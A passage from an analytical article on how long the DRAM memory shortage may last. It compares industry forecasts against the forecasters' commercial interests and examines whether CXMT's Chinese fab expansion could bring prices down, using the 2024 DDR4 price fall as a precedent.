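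Dell knows the market well because it buys so much memory, and it has about $95 billion of undelivered AI server orders. But it also benefits when customers fear a shortage and order early. Michael Dell said the company passes higher costs on to customers. Clarke said companies give scarce parts to their most profitable products first, which hurts buyers of cheap laptops whether or not the forecast for 2030 is right.

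Apple has been less specific about when the shortage might end. Tim Cook compared the extreme memory prices to a "100-year flood" and said that Apple had raised its own prices reluctantly. By November the company had warned of rising component costs. It was also close to a multi-year DRAM deal with Samsung starting in 2027, according to a Maeil Business Newspaper report cited by EconoTimes. Blaming memory helps Apple justify higher prices, but a long supply deal would suggest that it does expect memory to stay scarce.

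Memory suppliers have an even stronger interest in predicting a shortage, because worried customers accept higher prices and longer contracts.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | First price fall in early 2028, or late 2027 in a weaker market | Sells data to makers and buyers |
| Counterpoint | Stable prices around mid-2027 | Sells data to makers and buyers |
| Goldman Sachs | Very tight supply in 2027, more caution about 2028 | Advises and trades for investors |
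| Michael Dell | Worse in 2027; little new capacity before 2029 or 2030 | Sells servers and PCs |
| Micron's chief executive | 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026 | Sells memory |
| SK Hynix's chief executive | Shortage until 2030 | Sells memory |
| Adata's chairman | Shortage for another decade | Sells memory modules |

*Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the forecast from Adata, a Taiwanese module maker. Team Group, another module maker, also expects a worse imbalance between supply and demand in 2027, according to *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026). Module makers know first-hand how few chips they receive, but they also gain if shops stock up now. Neither company has special knowledge of AI spending in the 2030s.

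Several fabs are already under construction, so Michael Dell's four-year construction time is a weak basis for predicting relief in 2029 or 2030. TrendForce expects most new DRAM capacity to start up in the second half of 2027 and add useful output in 2028, according to DoNews' *DRAM供给持续紧张，NAND将于2027下半年趋宽松* (2026), a machine-written summary. CXMT's timetable for Shanghai is similar. The shortage would last until 2030 only if demand kept outgrowing the output of these new fabs.

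Dell's Clarke predicts that AI models will produce 87 times as much text and other output by 2030 as they do now. Even if he is right, memory demand need not grow nearly that fast, because better chips and software let each server do more. Clarke says that one of Dell's newest servers can replace up to 13 older ones, and that shipments of traditional servers are still falling.

Cloud companies' budgets may also limit demand. In August, TrendForce forecast that these companies' capital spending would rise by 50% in 2027 and that memory's share of it would grow from 47% to 68%. Their spending on memory would then more than double, while their spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9%. Cloud companies can't use more memory without more processors, so they would probably resist such a large shift.

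On 25 November TrendForce cut its forecast for DRAM makers' sales in 2027 to $1.15 trillion, which is still 69% more than in 2026, 권 reports. TrendForce's price forecasts imply that most of that growth would come from higher prices. The shortage looks more likely to ease in 2028 than to last until 2030, but that depends heavily on how much a handful of American companies spend.

### Could Chinese fabs lower prices sooner?

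A former head of Samsung's chip business has suggested that Chinese investment could lower prices from the second half of 2027. A former executive has less reason than a serving one to defend Samsung's prices, but may also know less about its current orders.

CXMT's new fabs are unlikely to have much effect by that date, because the company would only just be starting to sell chips from its first Shanghai lines. A price fall that year would have to come largely from weaker demand or from buyers delaying orders because they expect more supply.

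Citrini, which sells research to investors, also expects Chinese capacity to ease prices. Its view rests on an optimistic forecast of CXMT's capacity in 2030. Even if that forecast is right, most of the new capacity would arrive after TrendForce expects prices to start falling.

A better argument for Chinese capacity making a difference is that small gaps between supply and demand can move memory prices a lot. A phone or server is useless without memory, so buyers will pay a lot for the last chips they need. In March 2026 the research firm Gartner forecast that a 6.3% shortfall would raise prices by 125% that year, according to Pant (2026) in *Forecast*. TrendForce put the 2026 gap at only 1–2%, according to DoNews. CXMT's expansion would probably add memory equal to 5–6% of world output by 2028. If demand stood still, that would close TrendForce's gap and most of Gartner's.

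But demand is growing too. DoNews reports that TrendForce expects the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027 as HBM uses more wafers. TrendForce and Counterpoint both forecast CXMT's capacity, so their price forecasts presumably already include most of its growth. CXMT would have to build faster than they expect to bring prices down sooner than forecast. Without its expansion, though, the shortage would probably be worse and last longer.

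### The 2024 price fall

CXMT has helped push prices down before. It roughly doubled its monthly wafer output between early 2024 and early 2025, and Korean media reported that it was selling DDR4 at about half its rivals' prices. DRAMeXchange's contract price for a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell 36%, from $2.10 in July 2024 to $1.35 in November.

CXMT was one cause of that fall, along with weak phone and PC sales and device makers using up memory they had bought earlier in the year. CXMT made a heavy loss that year. The Big Three began to wind down DDR4 production, and by the end of May 2025 the chip's price was back up to $2.10.

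CXMT is likely to add about as many wafers in 2027 as it did in 2024, but in a very different market. In 2024 device makers had plenty of memory and little reason to try a new supplier, so CXMT had to compete on price. Much of its new output was also DDR4, which data-centre operators were already abandoning. Now its fabs are running at full capacity, its customers include large cloud companies, and it mostly makes memory that is scarce worldwide.

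Those conditions could change by 2028. If cloud companies cut their spending just as new fabs open in Shanghai and South Korea, CXMT would again have more chips than it could sell. A price war would hurt CXMT before its lower-cost rivals, but its state investors have tolerated losses before, so it might keep its fabs running and cut prices, as it did in 2024 while the Big Three reduced production.

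If contract prices fell by 10% a quarter from early 2028, they would halve by the third quarter of 2029. If they fell as fast as they did in late 2024, they would halve in just over six months. Even after halving, memory would still cost about three and a half times as much as in the third quarter of 2025, based on TrendForce's forecasts for 2027.
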